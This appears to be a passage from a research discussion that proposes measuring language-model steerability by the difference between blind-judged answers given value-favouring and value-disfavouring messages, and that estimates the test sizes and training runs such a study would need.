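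A better score would measure steerability directly. For each request, the builder would run the model once with a message that favors a value and once with a message that disfavors it. A judge would rate how strongly each answer expresses the value, without seeing either message, and the score would be the difference between the two ratings. Taking the difference mostly cancels out the effects of general quality, length and a pleasant style, and a model unaffected by its messages scores about zero. Running the same requests with no message would show whether training had also changed the model's default behavior, as role-play training did for the personality answers in *The Chameleon's Limit*.

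The differences between pools may be small, so detecting them would take a large test. The narrowest intervals in Kim and colleagues' comparisons on 921 items extended about 0.06 points either way, and halving that would take roughly 3,700 items. Those intervals also leave out variation between training runs, since Kim and colleagues trained each reward model once. Testing five levels of diversity with three training runs each would require 15 small models, compared with the 300 training sets Jung and colleagues used to test G-Vendi.
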